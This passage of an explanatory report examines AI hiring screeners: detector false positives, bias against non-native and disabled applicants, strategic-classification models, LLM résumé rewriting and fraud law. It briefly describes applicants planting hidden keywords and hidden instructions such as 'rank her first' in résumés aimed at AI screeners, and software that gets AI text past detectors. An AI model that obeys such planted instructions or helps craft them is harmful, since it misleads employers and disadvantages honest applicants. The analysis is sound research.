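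The benefit was largest for junior applicants, whose résumés contain the least information about them and who lose the most when cover letters stop being informative. But the interview takes up applicants' time. The 1,108 people who completed it in the first experiment spent a total of 550 to 740 hours on it. About three-quarters of the people invited never completed it. In the second experiment, 16% of those who dropped out had a new job five months later, compared with 21% of those who took the interview and failed. Aka and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people who complete the interview are more motivated, but it could also reflect who has a quiet room and 40 minutes free.

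## How often are honest applicants treated as cheats?

Any check for cheating will also flag some honest applicants. Vendors usually advertise how small a share of honest people their detector flags. But an employer judging a flagged applicant needs to know what share of flagged people are honest, which depends heavily on how common cheating is.

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 applicants, with figures invented for this example, 10% cheat. A detector catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest applicants.

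| | Applicants | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 1,000 | 800 |
| Honest applicants | 9,000 | 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,250 |

The detector is right about 95% of honest applicants, yet 450 of the 1,250 people it flags, or 36%, are honest. If *p* is the share of applicants who cheat, *c* the share of cheats the detector catches and *f* the share of honest applicants it wrongly flags, then

honest share of flags = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*)

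If only 1% of applicants cheat, the same detector flags 80 cheats and 495 honest people, so 86% of its flags are wrong. To reduce the share of wrong flags to 10%, it would have to flag no more than about one in 1,100 honest applicants.

### Hidden text with an innocent cause

Hidden text in résumés is about that rare. Zhang and colleagues' rule-based detector for text a reader can't see flagged 793 of 62,029 résumés, of which roughly 110 were probably innocent. That is a very good error rate, less than 0.2% of the clean résumés, but it still makes up 14% of the flags. DataSentinel, the general detector with 0.9% precision, flagged about 9,700 of 10,000 résumés, so an employer that rejected everyone it flagged would reject almost every applicant.

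The applicant may never notice the decorative text or file-conversion debris that sets off the detector, because the page looks normal on screen.

An applicant who fills in one of the templates with hidden text that Chen mentioned to Kingery also submits a list of skills that a stranger wrote. The researchers who checked the flags by hand judged intent from what the hidden text said. A template's list looks the same as one the applicant typed, so they would have counted this applicant as a cheat even if the applicant didn't know the list was there. The count of 110 therefore leaves out innocent template users, and nobody knows how many there are.

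### Detectors of AI-written text

SHRM quotes advice to run résumés through GPTZero before interviewing anyone. GPTZero estimates whether AI wrote a text. A rival company, Pangram, markets its detector directly to recruiters.

AI-text detectors have a bad reputation with people who write in a second language, mostly because of a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reprints the results. Seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native writers as AI-generated, but were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. This is probably because the detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict the next word. People with smaller vocabularies tend to write more predictable sentences, as LLMs do. When the researchers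 had ChatGPT make the non-native writers' word choices sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer of their essays.

The leading commercial detectors now do much better on text that people wrote unaided. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) included 192 résumés from before 2020 in its tests. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them and Originality.ai flagged 0.13%, while an older open-source detector flagged 69%. The researchers set each detector's threshold using the same texts they tested it on, which makes the results look better. Flagging none of 192 résumés is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%.

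Later tests gave similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, ran the June 2026 versions on 495 passages by established writers. Pangram and GPTZero again flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version of Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages that the researchers treated as human-written. That happens to match the one-in-10,000 error rate that Pangram claims in *Why Recruiters Need AI Detection*.

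None of these results is broken down by the writer's first language, so they don't show whether the old bias has gone. The largest recent test on non-native writing, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), ran 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts written before ChatGPT's release. Six detectors flagged at least 88% of the manuscripts, four flagged under 1%, and the other three flagged between 17% and 25%. After a native speaker had edited the manuscripts, one detector's error rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%. Paying for a human editor could therefore make an applicant's writing more or less likely to be flagged, depending on which detector the employer uses. The study has no native-speaking comparison group and leaves out commercial detectors, so it is more useful as a warning against free tools than as a guide for an employer using GPTZero.

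#### Polished text and short text

For most honest applicants, the bigger risk now is probably light AI editing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that after an LLM lightly polished research abstracts presumed to be human-written, Pangram flagged 64–80% of them and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. These flags aren't exactly errors, since an AI did change the text. But an applicant who wrote every fact themselves and had a chatbot fix the grammar could be treated the same as someone who invented a career.

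People who set out to deceive may do better. In the same study, software that disguises AI writing got more than 96% of the AI rewrites past the detectors. However, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram remained effective against the one such product they tried.

Pangram says it distinguishes light editing from fully generated text, and employers can reduce the problem by acting only on the clearest verdicts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram were rarely wrong when they labelled a whole essay "AI". Counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence results as well raised GPTZero's error rate about tenfold. A recruiter who rejects applicants on any hint of AI therefore gets a much higher error rate than the one advertised.

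Bias may also depend on the length of the text. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, cite a claim by the detection company Turnitin that its tool was biased against non-native writers only on texts under 300 words. Many answers on application forms are that short, so the claim is less reassuring for job applicants than for students writing essays. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) recommends against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

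Chambers and Kelley tested whether a detector flags autistic writers more often. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums, through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When they cut the posts to the same length, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, a difference of about five posts in every thousand. The detector is old, and the researchers could only guess who was autistic. The difference is a reason to test current detectors, but it doesn't predict how often they would flag autistic applicants.

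### Looking away, pausing and speaking flatly

The evidence for interview monitoring is much weaker. The software treats a glance to the side as a sign of reading, a pause as a sign of waiting for an answer, and an even voice as a sign of reciting. Many honest people do these things too. Someone who stutters may pause before a difficult word, an autistic applicant may avoid looking at the camera, and a blind applicant may not face it. An applicant working in a second language may need a moment to translate the question.

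There seems to be no independent test of how often these monitors flag honest applicants, disabled or otherwise. Fabric, whose software flagged 38.5% of interviews, doesn't publish its rate either. Even an average rate wouldn't show whether a monitor wrongly flags one group far more often than others. Suppose it flags 30% of honest applicants with a particular condition and 5% of the rest. If those with the condition make up 2% of honest applicants, the average is 5.5%, barely above the rate for everyone else.

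SHRM reports the view that more monitoring increases the false positives that penalise honest applicants, and arithmetic supports this. If an employer acts on any one of ten unrelated alarms, and each wrongly flags about 1% of honest applicants, nearly 10% of honest applicants will set off at least one.

The direct evidence on disability comes from interviews with 19 disabled applicants in *Surveilling Suitability* (Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues, 2026). They described discrimination by AI hiring interviews that treat typical behaviour as the standard and intrude on privacy. The study covers AI interviews in general, and its sample is too small to show how common the problem is. Glider AI, which sells hiring software, concedes that autistic candidates can score lower when software analyses eye contact and facial expression. The company has little reason to exaggerate a fault in the kind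 of product it sells, but it gives no measurements. IHRB's *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment* gives a hypothetical example of someone losing a job because a stutter took them past a video time limit. The same article says the consequences for disabled applicants are poorly understood.

### Who has been wrongly accused?

*Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports a Greenhouse survey of 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland, 89% of whom believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated. (The 90% figure for recruiters in the previous section probably comes from the same survey.) An employer who believed this had happened only once would still count towards the 89%, so the figure doesn't show how many applicants lost out. Greenhouse also sells AI interviews,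 which it proposes as the solution.

Individual cases are very hard to find. India TV (2026) describes one that an accountant posted on Reddit. He wrote that a panel made him keep his hands in view throughout a video interview and answer some questions with his eyes closed, then told him the system had flagged him for using AI. He denied it, and the article mentions no way to appeal. Nobody has verified the account, and the employer isn't named.

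The best-documented case comes from a university. *How a university's AI witch hunt derailed a student's career* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that Australian Catholic University wrongly accused students of cheating on the basis of an AI detector. One student was under investigation for six months, with "results withheld" on her transcript, and lost a graduate nursing job because of it. She at least knew what she was accused of and could contest it.

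Job applicants often get no reply at all, which may be why so few cases are known. In an April 2026 Enhancv survey of 1,066 American job seekers, half had been rejected in the past year without any human contact, and only 9.7% said an employer had ever clearly told them AI was involved. StaffingHub reports that 51% of American candidates weren't told the outcome after an AI interview, and that 38% never heard back at all. Hiring managers report more disclosure. In Resume Genius' survey, 35% said they always disclose their use of AI and 26% said they sometimes do. Both accounts could be true if the disclosure is in a privacy notice that few applicants read.

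These surveys ask about AI in general. There seem to be no figures on how many employers tell applicants they have been flagged for cheating or let them respond, whatever the law requires. An applicant who learns of a flag may still lack the information to contest it. When the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?* (2026), the same CV got different scores on different attempts, with little or no explanation of how the software had reached them. Generic AI-written CVs also scored higher than human-written ones, so an applicant who avoids AI for fear of a detector may score lower with the screener.

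There is good evidence that detectors make mistakes on human writing and that employers believe they have rejected real people. It is plausible that non-native, autistic or disabled applicants lose jobs to these mistakes more often than others, but no study has followed flagged applicants to find out. Applicants whom nobody has accused are also affected, though less seriously. *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026) reports that young job seekers are rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI.

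### Reject the applicant or remove the text?

An employer that finds hidden text can reject the applicant or delete the text and assess the rest. Rejecting all 793 flagged applicants in the hireEZ sample would have excluded about 110 people over a watermark or a decorative heading, plus an unknown number of template users. Deleting the text would have denied the other applicants the advantage they wanted without harming these people.

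The main argument for rejecting applicants whose résumés contain hidden text is deterrence. If employers merely ignore the text, applicants have little reason not to try it. Some employers also don't want to hire someone who tried to deceive them, especially for a job that involves money or legal compliance. Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply only to people who hid the text on purpose, and a detector can't determine intent. Rejection also deters applicants only if they know about it, and most rejected applicants never learn the reason.

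Deleting the hidden text and then asking the applicant about it seems better than either policy alone. The detectors mark the exact passage, so a recruiter can see within a minute whether it is a stray footer or a list of forty skills. About 1% of résumés are affected, so a recruiter would typically have one or two people to ask on a shortlist of 100. If an applicant can't explain a hidden instruction, the employer can still turn them down.

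The image-comparison detector sometimes marks visible text as hidden, so an employer that deleted all the marked text could erase a real qualification.

With AI-written text or a suspicious pause, there is nothing to delete, so the nearest equivalent is a second check before any rejection. In the illustrative example, suppose all 1,250 flagged applicants take another test with the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, 640 cheats and about 23 honest people fail both, and the honest share of those flagged drops from 36% to 3%. But the second check has to be of a different kind. A person who looks away while thinking will do it again in the next monitored interview, so a second gaze monitor would flag mostly the same honest people. A conversation about their work, or a short supervised task, would give them a fairer chance.

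## Does screening end up rewarding skill at gaming?

Honest applicants can lose out even when nobody suspects them of gaming, because other people's gaming raises the score they need. Researchers study this problem as strategic classification, the mathematics of decision rules when people change their data in response to the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard version, starting with the example of a school that learns that children do better if their parents own many books. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads, and the number of books stops being a useful predictor of how well a child will do.

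### How gaming raises the cut-off

The employer moves first, by publishing a scoring rule and a cut-off. Each applicant then decides whether to change their data. If *x* is the applicant's real data, *y* is the changed version and *c*(*x*, *y*) is what the change costs, the applicant makes the change when

value of passing > *c*(*x*, *y*)

and chooses the cheapest version that passes. The employer knows this in advance and picks the rule that will best sort people by their real data.

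Suppose passing is worth $100 to every applicant, each extra point costs $10 worth of time, and applicants will game even if they only break even. They will add up to ten points. The employer wants people with a real score of at least 70, but a cut-off of 70 lets in everyone from 60 upwards, so it raises the cut-off to 80. If everybody games, only those with a real score of at least 70 can reach that, and the employer picks exactly the people it wanted. But an honest applicant with 75, who used to pass, now fails, while a gamer with 71 gets through.

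Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough past cases to learn from, an employer can get as close as it likes to the best possible accuracy when costs are "separable". This roughly means that the cost of a change is the value of the new data minus the value of the old, as in this example. For some other kinds of cost, even finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable. The researchers don't consider secrecy a reliable defence, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

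Not all applicants game the screener, and this changes the result considerably. Suppose 1,000 applicants have real scores spread evenly from 50 to 100, and the 600 who score at least 70 are qualified. Suppose also that 10% of applicants game, which adds 10 points to their scores. With a cut-off of 70, 20 unqualified gamers get through. A cut-off of 80 keeps them out but rejects 180 qualified people who didn't game. If the employer minds both kinds of mistake equally, raising the cut-off makes sense only when more than half of applicants game.

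When an employer interviews a fixed number of people, the cut-off depends on the applicants' scores. If it interviews the top 400 of these applicants, the cut-off is 80 when nobody games, 81 when 10% of applicants add ten points, and 90 when everyone does. When everyone games, the employer interviews the same 400 people as when nobody does, so the tactic gives no advantage, but every applicant has spent $100. Hidden text similarly lost its advantage in the rankings by Baxi and colleagues when everyone used it.

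### Who pays for a higher cut-off?

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measure the cost to applicants. Their "social burden" is the average amount a qualified person would have to spend to pass:

social burden = E[cheapest cost of passing | qualified]

In the example, qualified applicants have real scores from 70 to 100. At a cut-off of 70, the burden is zero. At 80, a third of them need to add points. They add five on average, which costs $50, so the burden averaged over all qualified applicants is about $17. At 75, it is about $4. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, this burden rises whenever an employer becomes more accurate by guarding against gaming. They suggest choosing a cut-off between the one that ignores gaming and the one that fully allows for it.

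The burden also falls unevenly. If points cost one group twice as much as another, a cut-off of 80 costs qualified members of the first group about $33 each and those of the second $17, and the gap grows as the cut-off rises. The burden can be unequal even when points cost both groups the same. One of the paper's examples is a screener that counts grammatical errors. Careless applicants make more of them, but so do careful people writing in a second language, who then start with lower scores and need to gain more points to pass.

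The researchers tested the idea on 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the cut-off for loans widened the gap in burden between them. The difference in scores comes from the data, but the researchers had to assume how hard it is to raise a score by a point.

#### Mistakes that always favour the same group

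In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) studied which applicants the employer misjudges. Suppose each extra point costs one group $10 and the other $20, so that members of the first can add ten points and members of the second only five. The employer must use the same cut-off for both groups. A real score of 70 is still enough to do the job.

| Cut-off | Real score needed, $10 group | Real score needed, $20 group | Mistakes |
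|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 65 | 70 | Accepts unqualified people from the $10 group |
| 78 | 68 | 73 | Accepts some from the $10 group, rejects qualified people from the $20 group |
| 80 | 70 | 75 | Rejects qualified people from the $20 group |

Any cut-off outside this range produces more mistakes than one inside it. Within the range, every unqualified person who gets in belongs to the group with the lower cost of gaming, and every qualified person who fails belongs to the other. The researchers use "cost" to mean more than money, so the model also covers people who lack time, information or good English. Someone who refuses to game on principle effectively faces an infinite cost and must score 80 without gaming to meet a cut-off of 80.

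Hu and colleagues show that helping the disadvantaged group to game can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the employer most wants to avoid missing qualified people, so it starts with a cut-off of 75. It then pays part of the second group's gaming costs, lowering them from $20 to $12.50 a point. That group can now add eight points, so the employer can raise the cut-off to 78 without missing any qualified applicant. The employer also accepts fewer unqualified people from the first group.

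An applicant from the second group whose real score is 73 used to spend $40 to add two points and now spends $62.50 to add five. Nobody in that group gains, and the first group also has to reach a higher cut-off. Free AI writing tools could have the same effect if employers respond by demanding higher scores.

### Can a scoring rule reward real improvement?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, point out that some effort makes applicants better at the job, unlike the changes discussed so far, which are of no use to the employer. An applicant can prepare for an interview by learning useful material or by memorising answers found online. The employer would much prefer the first, but it sees only the scores, and both kinds of effort raise them.

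Suppose an employer scores both a résumé and a skills test, and an hour of an applicant's time has these effects:

| One hour spent on | Résumé score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the skill | +2 | +2 |
| Adding keywords to the résumé | +3 | 0 |
| Memorising leaked test answers | 0 | +3 |

If the employer counts only the résumé, adding keywords raises an applicant's score fastest. If it adds the two scores together, learning raises the total fastest, by four points an hour compared with three for each shortcut.

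If better AI tools raise the gain from each shortcut from three points an hour to five, an applicant who spends half an hour on each adds 2.5 points to each score. That is more than the same hour of learning would add to either score, so learning can't be the better choice under any weighting of the two.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that if applicants can raise their scores by moving effort from what the employer wants to something else, no rule that rewards higher scores will get them to do what the employer wants. If they can't, a simple weighted sum of the scores is enough. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adds that effective rules can be computationally hard to find, even when applicants know exactly how the employer scores them. An employer also won't know how many points an hour of each activity adds. So once shortcuts take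 little enough effort, reweighting the same measures won't help, and the employer needs a measure that shortcuts don't raise so easily, such as a supervised task.

Employers can also check applicants' claims. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues that the theory has neglected audit risk. In the opening example, suppose false points carry a one-in-four chance of a penalty equivalent to losing $200. The expected penalty is $50, which leaves gaming worth at most $50, or five points. The employer can then lower the cut-off from 80 to 75, and the honest applicant with 75 passes again. This works only if applicants know about the checks and the checks rarely catch honest people by mistake.

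### Giving every résumé the same AI help

Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, apply strategic classification to AI-written résumés. They first measured how much different LLMs raise a résumé's score by having eight LLMs improve 50 résumés from people in an occupation that matched the job and 50 from people in a different occupation. They told the LLMs not to add facts and didn't mention a particular job in the prompt. They then graded the results with Resume Matcher, an open-source scorer that compares words in the résumé and the job advert.

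For a product manager job at DoorDash, unqualified résumés rewritten by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3 had scores indistinguishable from those of qualified résumés that no LLM had rewritten. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral barely raised the average score. For a designer job at Google, which needs more specific skills, the better LLMs mainly helped qualified applicants. The changes could be ordinary. One project manager's summary began "Have skills in creating a prototype", and the résumé's score rose from 79.4 to 81.9 after an LLM rewrote it in fuller, more professional sentences.

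The gains also varied between résumés. In a larger set of 520, GPT-4o raised the scores of 75%, and Mixtral raised only half. A second rewrite changed much less than the first, and nearly all the LLMs made the résumés more alike. "Qualified" here means only that someone's occupation matched the job, so the test doesn't show how well anyone would have done the job.

#### Style, substance and a second chance

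Cohen and colleagues then built a model in which a résumé has two kinds of features, substance (skills, experience and education) and style (things like vocabulary and grammar). An LLM keeps the substance but replaces the style with its own, so how well the applicant originally wrote no longer matters. The LLM's style varies randomly from one rewrite to the next.

In the model, two groups of applicants have equally good résumés, but one group has a better LLM. Each applicant submits either their original résumé or the LLM's rewrite, whichever scores higher. The employer can't tell who used what, and wants to accept as many qualified people as possible without accepting anyone unqualified. For any given original résumé, an applicant with the better LLM is then at least as likely to be accepted as one with the worse LLM.

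Under the proposed "two-ticket" scheme, the employer uses its own LLM to rewrite every résumé it receives, scores both versions and keeps the higher score. Take an applicant whose original falls below the cut-off. If *q* is the chance that the applicant's own rewrite also falls short, and *h* is the chance that the employer's does, then

chance of passing = 1 − *qh*

Suppose the better LLM gets this résumé over the cut-off 60% of the time, the worse one 20% of the time and the employer's LLM 50% of the time. Without the scheme, the gap in the chance of passing is 40 percentage points. With it, the chances are 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, so the gap halves to 20 points. The new gap is always *h* times the old one, where *h* is the chance that the employer's rewrite fails to clear the cut-off. Each further rewrite by the employer multiplies the gap by *h* again, so three rewrites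 in total would reduce it to five points.

The scheme is guaranteed never to widen the gap or lower the share of qualified people the employer accepts. The guarantee depends most on the cut-off staying the same, which it will if the employer's LLM is no better than the best one applicants use. The employer has already set the cut-off high enough to keep out unqualified people who use that LLM, so another rewrite of the same quality won't get them in.

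If an employer rewrites résumés with an LLM stronger than the applicants' best, it could push unqualified ones past the old cut-off and have to raise it. Some applicants could then end up worse off, as with the subsidy. But the result about repeated rewrites requires the employer's LLM to be at least as good as the applicants' best. An employer can be sure of meeting both conditions only by matching the applicants' best LLM exactly, which it has no way of identifying. The researchers say the condition for a fixed cut-off is sufficient but not necessary, so a mismatch needn't be harmful.

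#### The test on 520 résumés

Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme on 520 real résumés from the technology sector, half from designers and half from project managers. They counted designers as qualified only for design jobs and project managers as qualified only for project management jobs. A random half of the applicants had GPT-4o, as did the employer, and the other half had a weaker LLM or none.

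| Job | Weaker group's LLM | Qualified people accepted, normal scheme | Accepted, two-ticket | Gap between groups, normal scheme | Gap, two-ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | None | 11% | 14% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% | 11% | 9 | 8 |
| Manager | GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 13% | 4 | 3 |
| Designer | None | 22% | 38% | 27 | 1 |
| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% | 30% | 15 | 8 |
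| Designer | GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 36% | 0 | 1 |

The scheme worked best for designers when half of them had no LLM, nearly eliminating the gap. It had much less effect on the manager job, where the employer still rejected at least 86% of qualified applicants, partly because it was trying to accept almost no unqualified ones. When the weaker group had no LLM, the scheme raised overall accuracy for managers from 54.8% to 56.3%, only slightly better than rejecting everyone, which would be right about half the time.

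The cut-off also changed slightly, rising from 84.3 to 86.1 in one check for the manager job. The researchers attribute this partly to how they had divided the résumés between the groups, and when they varied the division, the rise was only about half a point. The scheme still helped, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on meeting the condition exactly.

In this test, having any reasonable LLM mattered more than having the best one. The widest gaps were between people with GPT-4o and people with no LLM, and GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, nearly closed the gap. Similarly, Pagan and colleagues found that the choice of LLM for cover letters made little difference once the evaluators also saw the CV. Unequal access in 2026 therefore probably depends less on who pays for a subscription than on who knows that rewriting helps and is willing to do it. In a 2025 survey that Cohen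 and colleagues cite, 57% of respondents admitted using AI to create their résumé, which leaves a large minority who said they hadn't.

Rewriting every résumé with an LLM is inexpensive and needs no detector, so it can't lead to false accusations. But it equalises only style. This model treats an invented job or a hidden list of skills as substance, so the employer's LLM would keep it. The LLM might also add false claims. The researchers found none in the rewrites they read, but they read only some of them. They also assume that employers can't control the scorer they buy. An employer that can might benefit more from a scorer that ignores style.

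### Could skill at gaming be a job skill?

Applicants who can work out what an employer wants may also be good at working out what a manager or customer wants. If so, rewarding them in screening isn't necessarily a mistake. Psychologists call this skill the ability to identify criteria. *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work* (Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues, 2011) reviews the research and defines the skill as correctly perceiving what an assessment is measuring.

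To measure how well candidates can tell what is being assessed, researchers ask them after each exercise to write down what they think the assessors were looking for. Trained raters then score each guess from 0 to 3 for how closely it matches what the assessors actually rated. The exercises include structured interviews, personality questionnaires and assessment centres, where assessors watch candidates do simulated work tasks.

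People who are better at guessing the criteria they are assessed on get better ratings, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49 across the studies. This skill isn't simply intelligence, because its correlation with cognitive ability is only about 0.2 to 0.3. In one study, it also correlated with supervisors' ratings of job performance, at 0.27. Assessment centre ratings correlated with job performance at only 0.21, and this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for candidates' ability to identify the criteria. The assessment centre may therefore have predicted performance largely because it rewarded people for guessing the criteria.

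Studies of situational interviews, which ask what the applicant would do in an imagined situation, had similar results. In *Why do Situational Interviews Predict Job Performance?*, Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues (2014) gave mock interviews to 97 people whose supervisors also rated them. The interview stopped predicting those ratings when the researchers held the ability constant. In *Why Do Situational Interviews Predict Performance?*, Oostrom, Melchers and colleagues (2015) put 101 students through a two-day selection simulation. The results fully supported the idea that these interviews work by testing whether people can read a situation, but only moderately supported the idea that they reveal what people intend to do.

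A correlation of 0.27 is modest. Skill at guessing the criteria accounts for about 7% of the differences in supervisors' ratings, so plenty of people who have it are mediocre at their jobs. Supervisors may also rate people highly for knowing what the supervisor wants to see, which isn't quite the same as doing good work.

#### What happens if everyone knows the criteria?

If the ability to guess the criteria is useful evidence about a candidate, announcing them should make the assessment less predictive. Kleinmann and colleagues report some support for this. Scores from an assessment centre that hid its criteria correlated at 0.62 with candidates' scores in a second centre, compared with 0.34 for one that announced them. But the second centre also hid its criteria, so the higher correlation partly reflects both centres rewarding the same guessing skill. In a flight simulator study, researchers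 rated how directive people were and compared the ratings with how directive those people said they were in the cockpit a year later. The correlation was 0.43 when people hadn't been told what was being rated and −0.02 when they had.

Some studies found that announcing the criteria made an assessment better at measuring the intended qualities, while others found no improvement. An employer that tells applicants it is testing teamwork might therefore learn more about their teamwork but predict their overall job performance less well.

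Latham and Itzchakov (2021) argue in *The Effect of a Dilemma on the Relationship Between Ability to Identify the Criterion* that guessing the criteria helps only when the questions are badly written. Latham helped develop the situational interview, and each question in his version presents a dilemma. One asks what you would do if a capable teammate were ignoring other people's ideas while the group had a tight deadline and wanted a good grade. Knowing that the interviewer is assessing teamwork doesn't make the answer obvious.

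In the first two experiments, people who knew the criterion scored no better on questions that posed a dilemma. In the third, knowing it helped only when the researchers had removed the dilemma, and in the fourth, a dilemma weakened the link between guessing the criterion and doing well. The first experiment had 108 participants from an online panel, enough to detect a medium-sized advantage but not a small one. Together, the four experiments are still good evidence that employers can make this kind of gaming less rewarding by building dilemmas into their questions. None tested whether a chatbot can answer a dilemma well.

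### Does faking make an interview less useful?

Faking is common in interviews. *Tell me sweet little lies* (Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which 81% of applicants admitted at least one lie in their last interview, with an average of about two. Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether faking helps. In one, people told to act as if they badly wanted the job scored no higher than people told to be honest. In another, which offered $50 to the top scorers, those told to act this way did score higher.

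Buehl and colleagues interviewed the same people twice, once asking for honest answers and once asking them to respond as applicants. Scores were higher when people answered as applicants, and rose most for those with higher cognitive ability and those better at identifying what the interview was assessing. Successful faking therefore takes some skill.

Answers people gave as applicants predicted academic performance better than their honest answers did, but honest answers were better at predicting contextual performance, which means contributions beyond assigned tasks, such as helping colleagues. This makes sense if faking well takes some of the same mental abilities as studying but reveals little about how someone treats other people. However, the interview was simulated, and academic results are only a rough guide to job performance.

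An earlier study cited by Buehl and colleagues found that follow-up questions, which some employers hope will expose fakers, increased faking. They may give applicants another chance to embellish. The study predates live answer assistants and measured how much people faked, so follow-ups may still help an interviewer catch someone reading out an answer they don't understand.

#### Validity can hold up while the shortlist changes

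Researchers usually measure validity as a correlation across all applicants, which can hide large changes among the top scorers. Suppose 100 applicants have real scores of 1 to 100, and the screener measures them perfectly. Then the five applicants with real scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 each gain 40 points by gaming it. The correlation between real scores and the screener's scores falls only from 1 to 0.96, which most employers would consider excellent.

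| People shortlisted | Honest people displaced | Share of the shortlist that changes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 4% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% |

If gaming adds 40 points to the scores of two applicants whose real scores are 70 and 90, they displace the applicants with 96 and 97 from a shortlist of five. An applicant with a real score of 10 gains nothing from the same 40 points, because 50 is still too low to make the shortlist. The damage is therefore greatest when many people apply and the employer can interview only a few of them, which is also when the employer is most likely to use a screener.

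Kleinmann and colleagues note that personality questionnaires largely keep their validity in real selection, even though applicants often distort their answers. That is reassuring for an employer that wants to screen out the bottom half of a pool, but less so for one that hires only the top scorer, or for the honest applicant who came second.

### When does the reward make sense?

Rewarding gaming is defensible when the job requires the same skill and the applicant will use it at work. A salesperson has to work out what a customer wants, so an interview that favours people who can read the interviewer may select good salespeople. The same interview would be a poor way to choose a laboratory technician whose main task is to follow a procedure and report results honestly.

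Hidden keywords fail this test for any ordinary job, because copying a trick from social media takes no relevant skill. AI polishing is less clear-cut because many jobs now involve using AI. But the large score gains in Cohen's experiment came from one general prompt that anyone could have written, so a higher score shows that the applicant used an LLM but shows very little about how well they use one. An employer that wants this skill can test for it directly, as Pandium does with its coding test.

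Even a relevant skill is weak evidence if only some applicants had help. An applicant whose career adviser explained what the interviewer was looking for may score higher than one who worked out half of it alone. Applicants can also ask a chatbot what a question is meant to assess. Anyone who does is effectively taking an interview with announced criteria, while others are guessing. If the older transparency studies apply, that applicant's score would tend to rise and become less predictive of performance. Nobody seems to have tested this with LLMs, but live answer assistants make it easy to get such help during the interview.

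An employer can remove this advantage by telling all applicants what it is assessing. It may lose some evidence about who reads situations well, but it would lose much of that anyway as more applicants get help from AI. For jobs that depend on reading people, a role play could still test that skill. For most other jobs, announcing the criteria seems better than rewarding applicants for getting good advice.

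## What does the law say about applicants, employers and vendors?

Hardly any laws mention applicants gaming AI screeners, so courts and regulators have to apply older rules on fraud, discrimination and personal data. Most of the recent litigation concerns vendors. An applicant who games a screener is far more likely to lose the job than to be taken to court.

### What could happen to an applicant who games a screener?

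An applicant who claims a statistics degree she never earned is making a false statement of fact, whether the claim is in visible or hidden text, and employers in the US, UK and EU all have remedies for it. If she instead hides the word "forecasting" in her résumé and really can forecast, the word is true, so the employer would have to argue that hiding it was misleading. A hidden instruction to rank her first may be harder to treat as fraud, because fraud law mostly deals with statements and a command is neither true nor false.

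Most employment in the United States is "at will", so an employer can reject or dismiss someone for gaming a screener, or for almost any other reason except those that a statute forbids, such as race or age. On many application forms, applicants must also sign a statement that false or misleading information is grounds for dismissal.

To win a fraud claim, an American employer generally has to prove that the applicant knowingly made a false statement about something important, that the employer reasonably relied on it, and that it suffered a loss. If the false statement was in hidden text that only the software read, the employer must argue that it relied on the statement through the software. Loss is also hard to prove if the applicant was hired and did the job adequately. In the criminal case *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), however, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can prove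 wire fraud without showing that the victim lost money overall. But that case was about public works contracts, and prosecuting somebody over hidden text in a résumé would extend it considerably.

Gaming a screener can also reduce what an applicant recovers if the employer later discriminates against her. Under *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an employer that unlawfully dismisses an employee is still liable if it later discovers serious misconduct by her. But if the employer proves it would have dismissed her for the misconduct alone, it usually doesn't have to take her back, and back pay normally stops on the date it discovered the misconduct.

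English law applies more readily to hidden text. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a statement that they know is or might be untrue or misleading, to gain money or property. The Act covers statements submitted only to a machine, so hiding an invented job from recruiters is no defence. If the hidden keywords are true, fraud is harder to prove, because a prosecutor would have to show that hiding them was both misleading and dishonest.

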